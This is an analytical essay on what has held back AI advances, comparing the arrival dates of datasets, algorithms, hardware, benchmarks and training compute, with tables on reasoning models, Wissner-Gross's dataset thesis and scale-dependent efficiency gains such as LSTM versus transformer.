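OpenAI researchers had to justify requests for staff and GPUs with results, according to All Global News' *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, a reworded version of the TechCrunch article. Lightman said that OpenAI readily made o1 a priority once it had seen the evidence. Here again, the expensive part of the work depended on a convincing demonstration.

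Others doubted that the approach would be easy to copy. When the Q-star reports appeared, the forum comment *Why I strong-downvoted* argued that people had struggled for years to apply reinforcement learning to language models, so even a simple method might not spread quickly. This was half right, since DeepSeek and Moonshot took 14 months after the rumours to reproduce the approach, but only four months after o1's release.

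### The three times

The table measures time from Ling and colleagues' May 2017 paper for chain-of-thought prompting, and from STaR for both o1 and R1. The last column combines unused and working time because the dates when work started are uncertain.

| Advance | Last prerequisite to arrive | Ready date | Waiting (months) | Unused and working (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting, January 2022 | GPT-3 | May 2020 | 36 | 20 |
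| o1, September 2024 | STaR itself | March 2022 | 0 | 30 |
| o1, September 2024 | GPT-4, inside OpenAI | August 2022 | 5 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Mistral 7B, as a public base model | September 2023 | 18 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | o1, as a demonstration | September 2024 | 30 | 4 |

The 20-month figure for chain-of-thought prompting assumes that the technique would have worked on the original GPT-3. Worked examples roughly doubled the score of LaMDA, a model of similar size without instruction training, so researchers could probably have found the effect in 2020, though it was likely smaller than the table of GSM8K scores suggests for GPT-3.

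The most defensible row for o1 starts with GPT-4. If press reports are right, OpenAI had people working on the problem throughout, so almost all of the 25 months were working time. About 15 of those months came before the advance that Altman seems to have meant in November 2023, and ten came after. Researchers spent most of the first 15 months finding out what worked. Quicker researchers could have shortened that period, although they would still have needed a training run to test each idea.

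R1's 18-month wait for Mistral 7B is an upper limit, since nobody has tried the recipe on enough older models to know where it stops working. If o1 counts as a prerequisite, the gap between R1 and its last prerequisite is only four months. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after o1, and had probably begun work before o1 came out, since its GRPO paper was already seven months old by then.

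## Datasets, benchmarks and web text as prerequisites

DeepSeek-R1 learned from problems whose answers a program could check, and AlexNet learned from Li's million labelled photographs. In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that data had usually been the last prerequisite to become available before an advance. His short essay for the online magazine Edge, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, dates the algorithm and the dataset behind six of the most publicised AI advances.

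| Advance | Algorithm | Age (years) | Dataset | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 1984 | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 1991 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout, 1983 | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 1988 | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news pages, 2005 | 0 |
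| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sites, 2010 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects almost as well as people, 2014 | Convolutional network, 1989 | 25 | ImageNet contest images, 2010 | 4 |
| DeepMind matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 1992 | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, 2013 | 2 |

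The algorithm ages total 109 years and the dataset ages 16, for averages of 18.2 and 2.7 years. The ratio is 6.8, which Wissner-Gross gives as "about six". He inferred that researchers have often already published the right algorithm, and that the field might speed up breakthroughs tenfold by focusing on datasets.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Wissner-Gross dated algorithms and datasets by different rules. For five of the six algorithms, he writes that the system used a "variant" and gives the date of the original algorithm. For the datasets, he gives the date of the version the team used. Watson's documents count as one year old because IBM's copy was from 2010, but Wikipedia began in 2001. If Watson's data is dated from 2001, GoogLeNet's algorithm from AlexNet (2012) and the Atari algorithm from DeepMind's first deep network for those games (2013), the average ages become 10.8 years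 for algorithms and 4.2 for datasets. The datasets are still younger on average, but the ratio of the two ages falls from 6.8 to 2.6.

The algorithms also all date from between 1983 and 1992, while the advances run from 1994 to 2015, so the later advances were bound to show longer lags. Six famous cases are not a representative sample either. The transformer would have looked quite different in the table, because attention and the 2014 translation data Google used to test the transformer were both about three years old when it appeared.

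In at least two of the six cases, the team that made the advance also made the dataset. The Deep Blue team turned the grandmaster games into an "extended book", a table of scores for moves that strong players had chosen. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as its result. Both teams were working on data they needed themselves, so one would expect only a short lag between the dataset and the advance.

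The comparison also has no column for hardware. Dates for it exist in four of the cases.

| Advance | Dataset | Hardware | Age of hardware (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, May 1997 | 1991 | Redesigned chess chip, after February 1996 | About 1 |
| Google translation, 2005 | 2005 | Google's data centres, open to the team from 2004 | 1 |
| Watson, 2011 | 2010 | IBM Power 750 servers, 2010 | 1 |
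| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 2010 | A GPU good enough for AlexNet, 2010 | 4 |

In these four cases, the hardware was on average 1.75 years old and the data 2.75. Deep Blue is the clearest example. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) lists the grandmaster games as one of five factors in the win, along with a custom chip, a parallel machine, deeper search of forcing moves and a complex evaluation function. The extended book, which drew on those games, was already in use in 1991. Deep Blue had it when it lost to Kasparov in February 1996. It won in May 1997, after IBM had redesigned the chip and more than doubled the number of them, to 480. In the second game of the 1997 match, the extended book chose or influenced ten moves before it ran out.

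Franz Och, who led Google's translation work, came from the University of Southern California, where his group's few machines took days to translate one sentence. He told Xconomy (*Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity*, 2011) that the group had been "CPU-constrained, RAM-constrained", and he expected Google's data centres to move the project forward by several years at once. Google also had the web text, so this case doesn't show how much of the progress came from hardware and how much from data. Watson also needed a lot of hardware. According to Dow's *A Hardware & Software Overview* (2011), an early version took two hours to answer a question on one processor. The final system had 2,880 processor cores, and two hours divided by 2,880 is 2.5 seconds, about the speed a quiz show needs. IT Jungle reports that Watson moved to those servers the year before the match.

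The datasets were new when these advances came, but the computers were usually just as new, so Wissner-Gross's averages can't show which of the two had been holding the advances back.

### Web text for language models

The text used to train GPT-2 and GPT-3 is a better test, because its history is well documented and the advance came much later than the data.

Google had more than enough web text by the mid-2000s. In August 2006, Franz and Brants reported in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* that their team had processed a trillion words from public web pages. Google did not release the pages, only six DVDs of counts for word sequences up to five words long that occurred at least 40 times. Nobody could learn from these counts how a paragraph is structured. By 2007 Google was training translation models on up to two trillion tokens (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007, *Large Language Models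 in Machine Translation*).

Researchers outside companies like Google had to wait for Common Crawl, a non-profit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to copy web pages and give them away. Elbaz told MIT Technology Review (*A Free Database of the Entire Web May Spawn the Next Google*, 2013) that he had noticed researchers with ideas about web data felt they had to take jobs at Google to try them. Common Crawl's data goes back to 2008, but according to *Financing Common Crawl*, it had begun distributing the data by October 2011. The archive then covered about 5 billion pages.

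| Collection | First described or released | Size | Notable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | October 2011 | About 5 billion pages | Source of most later collections |
| BookCorpus | June 2015 | 11,000 books, about 1 billion words | GPT (2018) |
| WebText | February 2019 | 8 million pages; a public copy has about 9 billion tokens | GPT-2 |
| C4 | October 2019 | About 750 gigabytes | Google's T5 |
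| GPT-3's training text | May 2020 | 300 billion tokens | GPT-3 |
| The Pile | December 2020 | About 825 gigabytes from 22 sources | Open models |
| Dolma | August 2023 | 3 trillion tokens | Allen Institute's OLMo |
| FineWeb | April 2024 | 15 trillion tokens | Open models |

The 2011 archive had about 600 times as many pages as the 8 million that supplied GPT-2's text. In *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl* (2014), Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen extracted 975 billion English tokens from the 2012 and 2013 crawls, after removing duplicate lines. They did this six years before GPT-3, which trained on a third as many tokens. The work did not need a data centre. Language detection for the whole archive ran within a week, and one machine built a model from 535 billion tokens in 8.2 days.

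In 2014, Buck and colleagues used web text to count sequences of up to five words, which let a program predict the next word from the previous four. Adding these counts to standard translation systems raised their BLEU scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points. With the usual method of the time, web text therefore improved translation only modestly and did not produce a model like GPT-3. That also required a network that could use long passages and enough compute to train it.

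GPT-3 also reverses the order in Wissner-Gross's table, because its main data source was older than its architecture. By May 2020, the Common Crawl archive had been public for more than eight years and the transformer for about three.

### What filtering added

Most raw web text is low quality. In the 2012 and 2013 Common Crawl data, the line "Add to" occurred 1.37 billion times and "Share" 816 million times, and removing repeated lines cut the English text by about 80%. OpenAI avoided Common Crawl for GPT-2 because of its low quality and instead used pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For GPT-3 it returned to Common Crawl, starting from 45 terabytes of compressed data, according to *Common Corpus* (2025).

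C4's filters were simple. Google's researchers kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, dropped pages with very few sentences, and removed any page containing a curly bracket, which usually meant stray computer code. They then trained the same network on the filtered text and on an unfiltered version eight times larger. The network trained on the filtered text did better on every group of tasks, scoring 71.4 against 68.0 on one collection of language-understanding tests, for example. A programmer could have written those rules in 2011. Some later filters were not possible then, because they use a trained classifier to predict which pages will improve a model, and building that classifier requires earlier models.

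*Pretraining progress is mostly data* measured the value of better training text by training models on combinations of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, at several compute budgets up to 10^19 FLOP. It evaluated each model on ten fairly easy tests and reported the results as compute-equivalent gains, meaning how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. At the largest budget, the gain was 12.0x from replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text and 3.7x from replacing the GPT-2 recipe with the 2025 recipe.

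There are reasons to be careful with these figures. The largest budget is about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's, and according to the write-up, small models gain more from clean text because they have less room to store what they are trained on. The Pile scored worse than the 2019 web text, probably because its medical papers, patents and legal opinions don't help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary prose. The gains from better text and better recipes also overlap. Multiplying them would give 2025 text with a 2025 recipe a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or 44, but the measured joint gain is a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years.

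Still, a factor of 12 from filtering public web pages is large. The raw text was already available to anyone through Common Crawl, so this part of the chain was limited by ideas and by the compute needed to test filters.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed test with a fixed way of scoring. It counts as a prerequisite because it lets people outside a project see that a new method works and by how much, even though nobody needs one to build a system. Without one, researchers must rely on peer review or on agreement about theory, which is slow to build. AIhub credits benchmarking with much of machine learning's pace for this reason.

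Machine translation had good benchmarks early. *The machines do the translating* (Och, 2005) reports that the US standards institute NIST has run a yearly evaluation since 2001 and that Google entered it in 2005. Och had already done well in government-sponsored translation contests while at university. He told Xconomy that people at Google saw the results and invited him, which gave him access to the company's data centres.

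The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) runs a similar contest, with new test articles and professional translations of them every year. Moses, Bahdanau's network and the transformer all translated the English-to-French version of its 2014 test, which had 3,003 sentences. Because everyone had translated the same sentences, the transformer team could compare its model with systems from Google and Facebook in one table without rebuilding them. The yearly change of articles also matters, and Buck and colleagues chose the newest test set because older test sentences might have appeared in their web text.

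Faults in a benchmark can lower models' scores, as happened with the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Princeton researchers released it in October 2023 with 2,294 real problem reports from 12 public Python projects. For each problem, a system must change the project's code so that a set of automatic tests passes. The best model at first solved about 2%. In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 programmers to check 1,699 of the problems and rejected 68% of them because the description was too vague, the tests failed correct solutions, or there was some other fault. It kept 500 sound problems as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o model scored 33% on the cleaned set, up from 16% on the full set.

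The cleaned problems may also have been somewhat easier, which could explain part of the difference. But a test that marks right answers wrong hides progress, and a group that relied on it might have dropped a method that was working. The problems also come from public code, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. WMT largely prevents this by using new articles each year. Models soon solved nearly all of GSM8K, the reasoning benchmark, so it no longer distinguished between good models.

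*Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, points out that a dataset also defines the problem. Researchers who use it accept its definition of success. For a decade, computer vision largely meant sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

### "Only new datasets"

In 2025 the researcher Jack Morris pushed Wissner-Gross's idea further. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* reprints his essay. Morris counts four large steps and matches each to a source of data that researchers were using at scale for the first time:

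- AlexNet and ImageNet
- the transformer and the text of the web
- RLHF and human judgements of text
- reasoning models and verifiers, meaning programs such as calculators and compilers that check an answer

In his view, the methods were old. Supervised training goes back to Shannon's work in the 1940s and reinforcement learning of this type to 1992. He argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, researchers would have learned from the web with LSTMs or something else. He cites a group that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it matched a transformer on the same data. He takes this to mean that a dataset limits how much any network can learn from it.

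After a year of training models, OpenAI researcher jbetker wrote in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that they all came to resemble their training data to an extraordinary degree, whatever the settings. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2, which have nearly the same architecture but very different abilities, and attributes almost all of the difference to data. It acknowledges that its evidence is experience, not measurement. It proposes testing the claim by training old and new recipes on old and new text, which is close to what *Pretraining progress is mostly data* later did.

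The dates fit Morris's argument less well than his list suggests. Only ImageNet was a new dataset that arrived shortly before the advance. By 2017, Google had had the web text for over a decade, and the public had been able to download it for more than five years. Human judgements could always be bought, and Christiano's group was already buying them in 2017, five years before the InstructGPT paper to which Morris dates RLHF. Calculators and compilers are older than AlexNet, and Ling's algebra problems were public in 2017. In three of his four cases, the data or the means to make it existed before the method that used it. Morris partly concedes this when he writes that transformers "unlocked" the web.

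His claim that another design would have done as well also depends on scale. On a single small model, the state-space design may match the transformer, but the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. In tests by Gundlach and colleagues, improvements that save the same fraction of compute at every size gave less than a tenfold gain altogether, under 10% of the total gain when they extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Most of the rest came from a few scale-dependent methods. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP, like the one that found 12.0 for data and 3.7 for models, would miss most of the gain from those methods. The experimenters acknowledge this and add that much model research went into making very large runs possible, by stopping them from breaking down or running out of memory.

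The effects of better algorithms and better data are easier to separate in image recognition, because the dataset stayed the same for years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that better algorithms on ImageNet were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. Ideas clearly mattered there, even without new data. The usual figures for language models can't separate the two effects, because what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" includes better data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out.

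Whichever side is closer to the truth, better data comes partly from research. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who noted that many past improvements to text datasets look like things automated researchers could find by filtering the text differently, training a small model and comparing the results. Faster researchers would speed up that work, up to the limit set by the test runs.

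### Training environments

Since 2024, much of the new training data for language models has consisted of environments, which are programs where a model can act and then receive a reward. For example, the task might be to get a refund for a jacket on a copy of a shopping website. The model receives the page, clicks or types, and receives the updated page. When it stops, a checker looks in the site's database for a refund on the right order and returns 1 if it finds one and 0 if it doesn't. The training program collects several attempts and updates the weights as it does for mathematics problems. Wissner-Gross had already counted an environment as a dataset in 2016, when he included the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of playable Atari games.

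*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* reports that by August 2025 AI companies were buying near-exact copies of sites such as Airbnb and Amazon, along with browsers, terminals and file systems, and recordings of people using them. It estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had yearly revenue of about $1 billion. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Benchmarks have become training material too. In December 2024 a group led from Berkeley released SWE-Gym, 2,438 coding tasks in SWE-bench's format, for training models instead of testing them. *TasteVal*, a 2026 test that gives an AI system a GPU and a budget, has a task, tools, limits and a score, as a training environment does.

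A web page is useful for training any model, so one copied in 2008 could still help to train GPT-3. An environment, like the maths problems that trained R1, is useful only for training a model that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at it. Tasks therefore stop being useful as models improve, and tasks that are too hard are useless until a better model exists. Nobody in 2015 could have stockpiled environments for today's models with much idea of which ones would work.

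People therefore have to keep spending working time on building environments. Many people can build different ones at once, just as Mechanical Turk workers labelled ImageNet's images in parallel, which keeps the calendar time short. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* nonetheless treats this labour as a reason to expect slower progress, because a system that needs experts to build an environment for every skill lacks the ability to learn that general intelligence would require. That argument is weaker if language models can write sound tasks and checkers, since most of the human labour would disappear, leaving the compute for the attempts.

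## How much compute the advances needed

An idea may need far more compute to clearly beat the method it replaces than researchers needed to find it and check that it works. This was true of the transformer. Google's team trained each version on one machine with eight GPUs, but the transformer's lead over LSTMs has probably kept growing at every larger scale since.

### The cost of finding an idea

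*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 techniques for training language models. The techniques were used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each technique, Barnett read the paper that introduced it and added up the FLOP used for every model the researchers trained. He also recorded the combined speed of their chips, because some techniques need many GPUs for only a short test.

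| Technique | What it does | Total FLOP | Chip speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits rare words into common pieces | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | Replaces recurrence with attention | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| Rotary position embedding | Marks word order by rotating queries and keys | 9.6 × 10^19 | 1,000 |
| FlashAttention | Calculates attention with less movement of data | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
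| ZeRO | Divides a large model's training among many GPUs | Negligible | 50,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Splits compute between model size and text | 1.05 × 10^23 | No figure |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10^23 | No figure |

Barnett's total for the transformer may be too low. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that their two big translation models alone took 4.6 × 10^19 floating-point operations. Nineteen versions of the base model would add about 6 × 10^19, for a total nearly three times Barnett's. Even that is tiny by current standards, since a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do it in about three days.

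Nine of the 36 techniques took almost no FLOP. Most of these change how GPUs carry out a calculation without changing the result, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. They could still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, for example, used chips that together were about as fast as 50 H100s.

Among the other techniques, the FLOP per technique grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Chip speed grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year, but speed per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth and researchers must also have spent more.

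Barnett asked whether a legal limit on compute would slow research. Either a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the techniques. By his estimates, 21 of the 36 techniques took less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, but these are mostly old. Of the eight techniques from 2024, seven took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If the growth in compute continued, the typical technique would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

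The estimates leave out failed runs and other unpublished work, such as most of the "countless" variants Niki Parmar tried for the transformer. They also exclude the earlier work each technique builds on, the later, larger runs that confirmed it, and techniques that companies have kept secret. The research therefore used more compute than the estimates show. But researchers tend to use the compute they have, and a team with less might have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. So Barnett treats his figures as a minimum for the compute people used, not for the compute they needed.

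A count of techniques also gives each one the same weight. If one saves 5% of the compute and another saves 98%, the fact that half of them could be developed with limited compute is a poor guide to how much of the progress could be.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Gundlach and colleagues define compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. The gain is f(C) if the new method trained with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method trained with compute C. The function f is constant for some techniques and varies with C for scale-dependent ones.

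In the 2017 English-to-German translation results, for example, Facebook's ensemble of convolutional networks scored 26.36 BLEU after 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP of training, while the base transformer scored 27.3 after 3.3 × 10^18. The transformer scored higher with about 1/23 of the compute, so its gain in compute efficiency was at least 23-fold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) combines this comparison with a similar one for French and estimates the gain at 20- to 50-fold.

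That range depends on which system the transformer is compared with. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to gain a point of BLEU. Against GNMT, Google's single LSTM system, the same calculation gives a factor of at least 7. The upper end of 50 comes from the French result, and it holds only if the higher of the big transformer's two published scores is correct.

### LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain at several scales instead of one. They trained LSTMs and modern transformers of between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters on the same web text, and fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached for a given compute:

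LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove. Setting each formula equal to a loss of 4.4 and solving for C gives about 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP for the LSTM and about 3.4 × 10^16 for the transformer, which is 25 times less. The published figure is 29, and the difference probably comes from rounding in the published constants. At the easier target of 5.3, the transformer needs 7.9 times less compute.

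The gain grows because the two exponents differ. At equal loss, the transformer's compute rises as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.067/0.093, or 0.72. The gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, so it rises as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the gain. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77.

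Most other changes did not behave this way. Gundlach's group also trained an older style of transformer, with four later refinements reversed. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. The refinements lowered the curve a little but hardly changed its slope. In separate tests on a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, the group swapped one component at a time. Rotary position embedding gave a gain of 1.44 over the 2017 sine and cosine pattern, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

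Multiplying the separate gains of the four refinements predicts a total improvement by a factor of 3.55, but together they gave only 1.33. The group compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its parts don't suit each other, so this test would overrate the modern engine. Adding up the benefits of techniques from separate papers can therefore greatly exaggerate progress.

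### Where the gains came from

To estimate the total gain between 2012 and 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Because gains multiply, they compared the logarithms of the gains, which add.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
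| Everything else they could account for | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the group estimates that all the algorithmic progress of the period gave perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would give over ten years.

The total of 3,360 is a long extrapolation from small models. When the group made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. Tuning is a larger worry, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap with transformers.

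Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier used data from hundreds of published models to estimate a 22,000-fold gain over the same years. Better data and tokenisers, which Gundlach's group left out of its total, could explain some of the remaining 6.5-fold difference. The earlier estimate may also be too high. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that it mixes up the effects of better algorithms and larger budgets, and that correcting this could reduce it about tenfold.

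Scale-dependence also makes "the rate of algorithmic progress" ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Suppose it always needs half the compute of an ordinary transformer. Ever larger mixture-of-experts models then show no progress relative to the transformer, because the gain stays at 2x, but they improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, even though the algorithm hasn't changed.

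### Tests at two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same idea. They added techniques to a GPT-2-style model at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and trained each version for 50,000 steps. They measured the gain as the number of steps the plain model took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the altered model took to reach that loss. If the altered model never reached it, they compared the two at the altered model's lowest loss.

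| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention shares one set of keys and values among all the heads, and sparse attention lets each word look at only some of the earlier words. Both made the small model worse and left the larger one about level with the plain model. This fits the pattern of techniques that need scale, although neither had yet shown a benefit. The larger model's figures are puzzling, because sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 against the plain model's 3.542, which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's own definition.

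Sanderson's group and Gundlach's group agree that the largest gains come from scale-dependent changes, but they differ on how gains combine. For the small model in Sanderson's study, multiplying the separate gains of layer normalisation, rotary embedding and FlashAttention predicts a 3.65-fold total gain, and the measured gain was 3.48-fold. Gundlach's group found that the combined gain fell much further short of the predicted one. This may be because it removed parts from a finished modern transformer, while Sanderson's group added them to a bare one.

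The two groups also disagree about mixture-of-experts models. Gundlach's group assumed a constant twofold gain, while Sanderson's group interpreted published results as showing a gain of 7 to 11 times, with most of the benefit at large scale. If Sanderson's group is right, the 88% figure is too low.

### Why small tests can miss a good idea

An idea can be cheap to try and still look useless until budgets grow. The clearest case is the correction to Kaplan's law. Gundlach's group derived a formula for how much compute a developer saves by switching to Chinchilla's split:

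| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |

Even a careful team comparing the two at 10^19 FLOP would have found no difference. (The formula uses DeepMind's original constants, so the gains at the largest amounts of compute are probably somewhat too large.) Similarly, chain-of-thought prompting helped large language models but not most small ones.

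The transformer is a less clear case. According to Sanderson and colleagues, a 2021 study of speech models by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found LSTMs more efficient than transformers at small scales. For text, the fitted curves for the two architectures cross at about 10^13 FLOP, a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit, so the crossing point is only a guess. By 10^16 FLOP, the transformer needed about a seventh as much compute as the LSTM, a difference a careful researcher would have noticed.

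A less careful small-scale test might not have shown the transformer's advantage. The Google team's first prototype only matched LSTMs, so it must have failed to capture whatever advantage the design had at that scale. With little compute, ordinary mistakes in the code or settings can hide the whole gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, argues that more compute therefore makes such ideas easier to notice. In a world without the transformer, a good version built in 2026 would need a thousandth of the compute an LSTM needs, and even a very bad version might need only a hundredth, a gain nobody could overlook.

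Researchers can test whether an idea depends on scale without a large budget. Gundlach's group ran its final experiments in three days on eight V100 GPUs, which are older and slower than H100s. For every design, it tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes, then compared the slopes of the scaling curves as well as the results at one size. Few teams test a new idea this thoroughly, because most ideas fail and the extra runs take more compute than a single comparison.

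### Training compute since 1952

An idea that depends on scale becomes useful sooner when compute budgets grow faster. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 well-known systems. From 1952 to 2010 it doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled about every 6 months. A separate group of models, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones.

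The early trend rests on only 19 systems, and the authors say they chose the large group by intuition. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had earlier estimated that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, but they used only 15 systems and did not separate the large models from the rest.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which grew out of the 2022 study, reported in its September 2025 update that training compute had grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. Most of the growth came from higher spending. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the same data to August 2026 and finds the record still growing exponentially, though developers have not disclosed the figures for many recent models.

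At 4.4 times a year, training compute grows tenfold in about 19 months, compared with about six years before 2010. The transformer's gain over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. On the recent trend, the gain therefore nearly doubles about every 19 months, even with no improvement to the transformer itself.

The compute used to develop the techniques in Barnett's list grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, much more slowly than the compute of finished models. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that researchers now develop ideas at a shrinking fraction of the scale at which companies will use them. If so, a scale-dependent idea is more likely to look poor in its first test than it was ten years ago.

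### Evidence from 2026

No study published in 2026 has repeated the LSTM comparison at a much larger scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes such a test, which would need to measure how much capability improves at fixed compute for several very different compute budgets. The paper left the test to future work, and its own estimates assume that algorithms help equally at every scale.

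The best evidence against a strong reading of Gundlach's result is how much faster people can now train a model as good as GPT-2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, all of it after the transformer was introduced. Gundlach's ablations would suggest a much smaller improvement. Part of the difference arises because code that uses the chips better shortens training time without changing the FLOP. GPT-2 is also much larger than the models in the ablations. Still, a 700-fold improvement is hard to reconcile with the view that progress at a fixed scale has been slow.

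Forethought reaches a middle position. It uses an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, which extrapolated to 2025 and found a 21,400-fold total gain. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain falls to 155-fold, so the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of this smaller gain came from the switch to transformers.

Forethought's essay also cites a study in which filtering the training text helped small runs and hurt large ones. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* measured a 12-fold gain from better text at 10^19 FLOP, but that gain would shrink at the scale of current models if the study's result holds. Nobody has yet published a curve showing how gains from reinforcement learning on checkable answers vary with compute, though in several studies small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones.

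## Could these advances have come earlier?

Some researchers argue that deep learning could not have arrived much sooner because computers were too slow. Others point to machines that could have trained famous models years before anyone tried. These views conflict less than they seem to, because "could have" can mean either what was possible for someone who already knew the answer or what a researcher at the time had good reason to try.

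### The price of a modern model in 1946 and 2012

Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson of MIT FutureTech make the fullest case that hardware held deep learning back. They first point out that the ideas were old. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing deep networks by 1962, and researchers found early versions of backpropagation several times before it came into general use. They add that data also depended on hardware, since the text of the web exists only because millions of people could afford computers. In 1988, IBM's translation system Candide had to learn from the records of the Canadian parliament, which were just large enough for a model that counts short runs of words.

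The rest of the case is a calculation of what 10^26 FLOP, about the training compute of Claude Opus, would have cost on older machines. ENIAC ran at 500 FLOP per second and could have done about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP over its nine-year life, so 10^26 FLOP would have taken 700 trillion ENIACs. At about $12 million each in today's money, including electricity, they would have cost about $9 billion trillion, or 70 million times the world's current yearly output.

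For 2012 they use Titan, then the leading supercomputer, and assume it ran at a quarter of its peak speed. Over seven years one Titan could have done 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the job would have needed 67. At $97 million each plus power, that comes to $12 billion in today's money.

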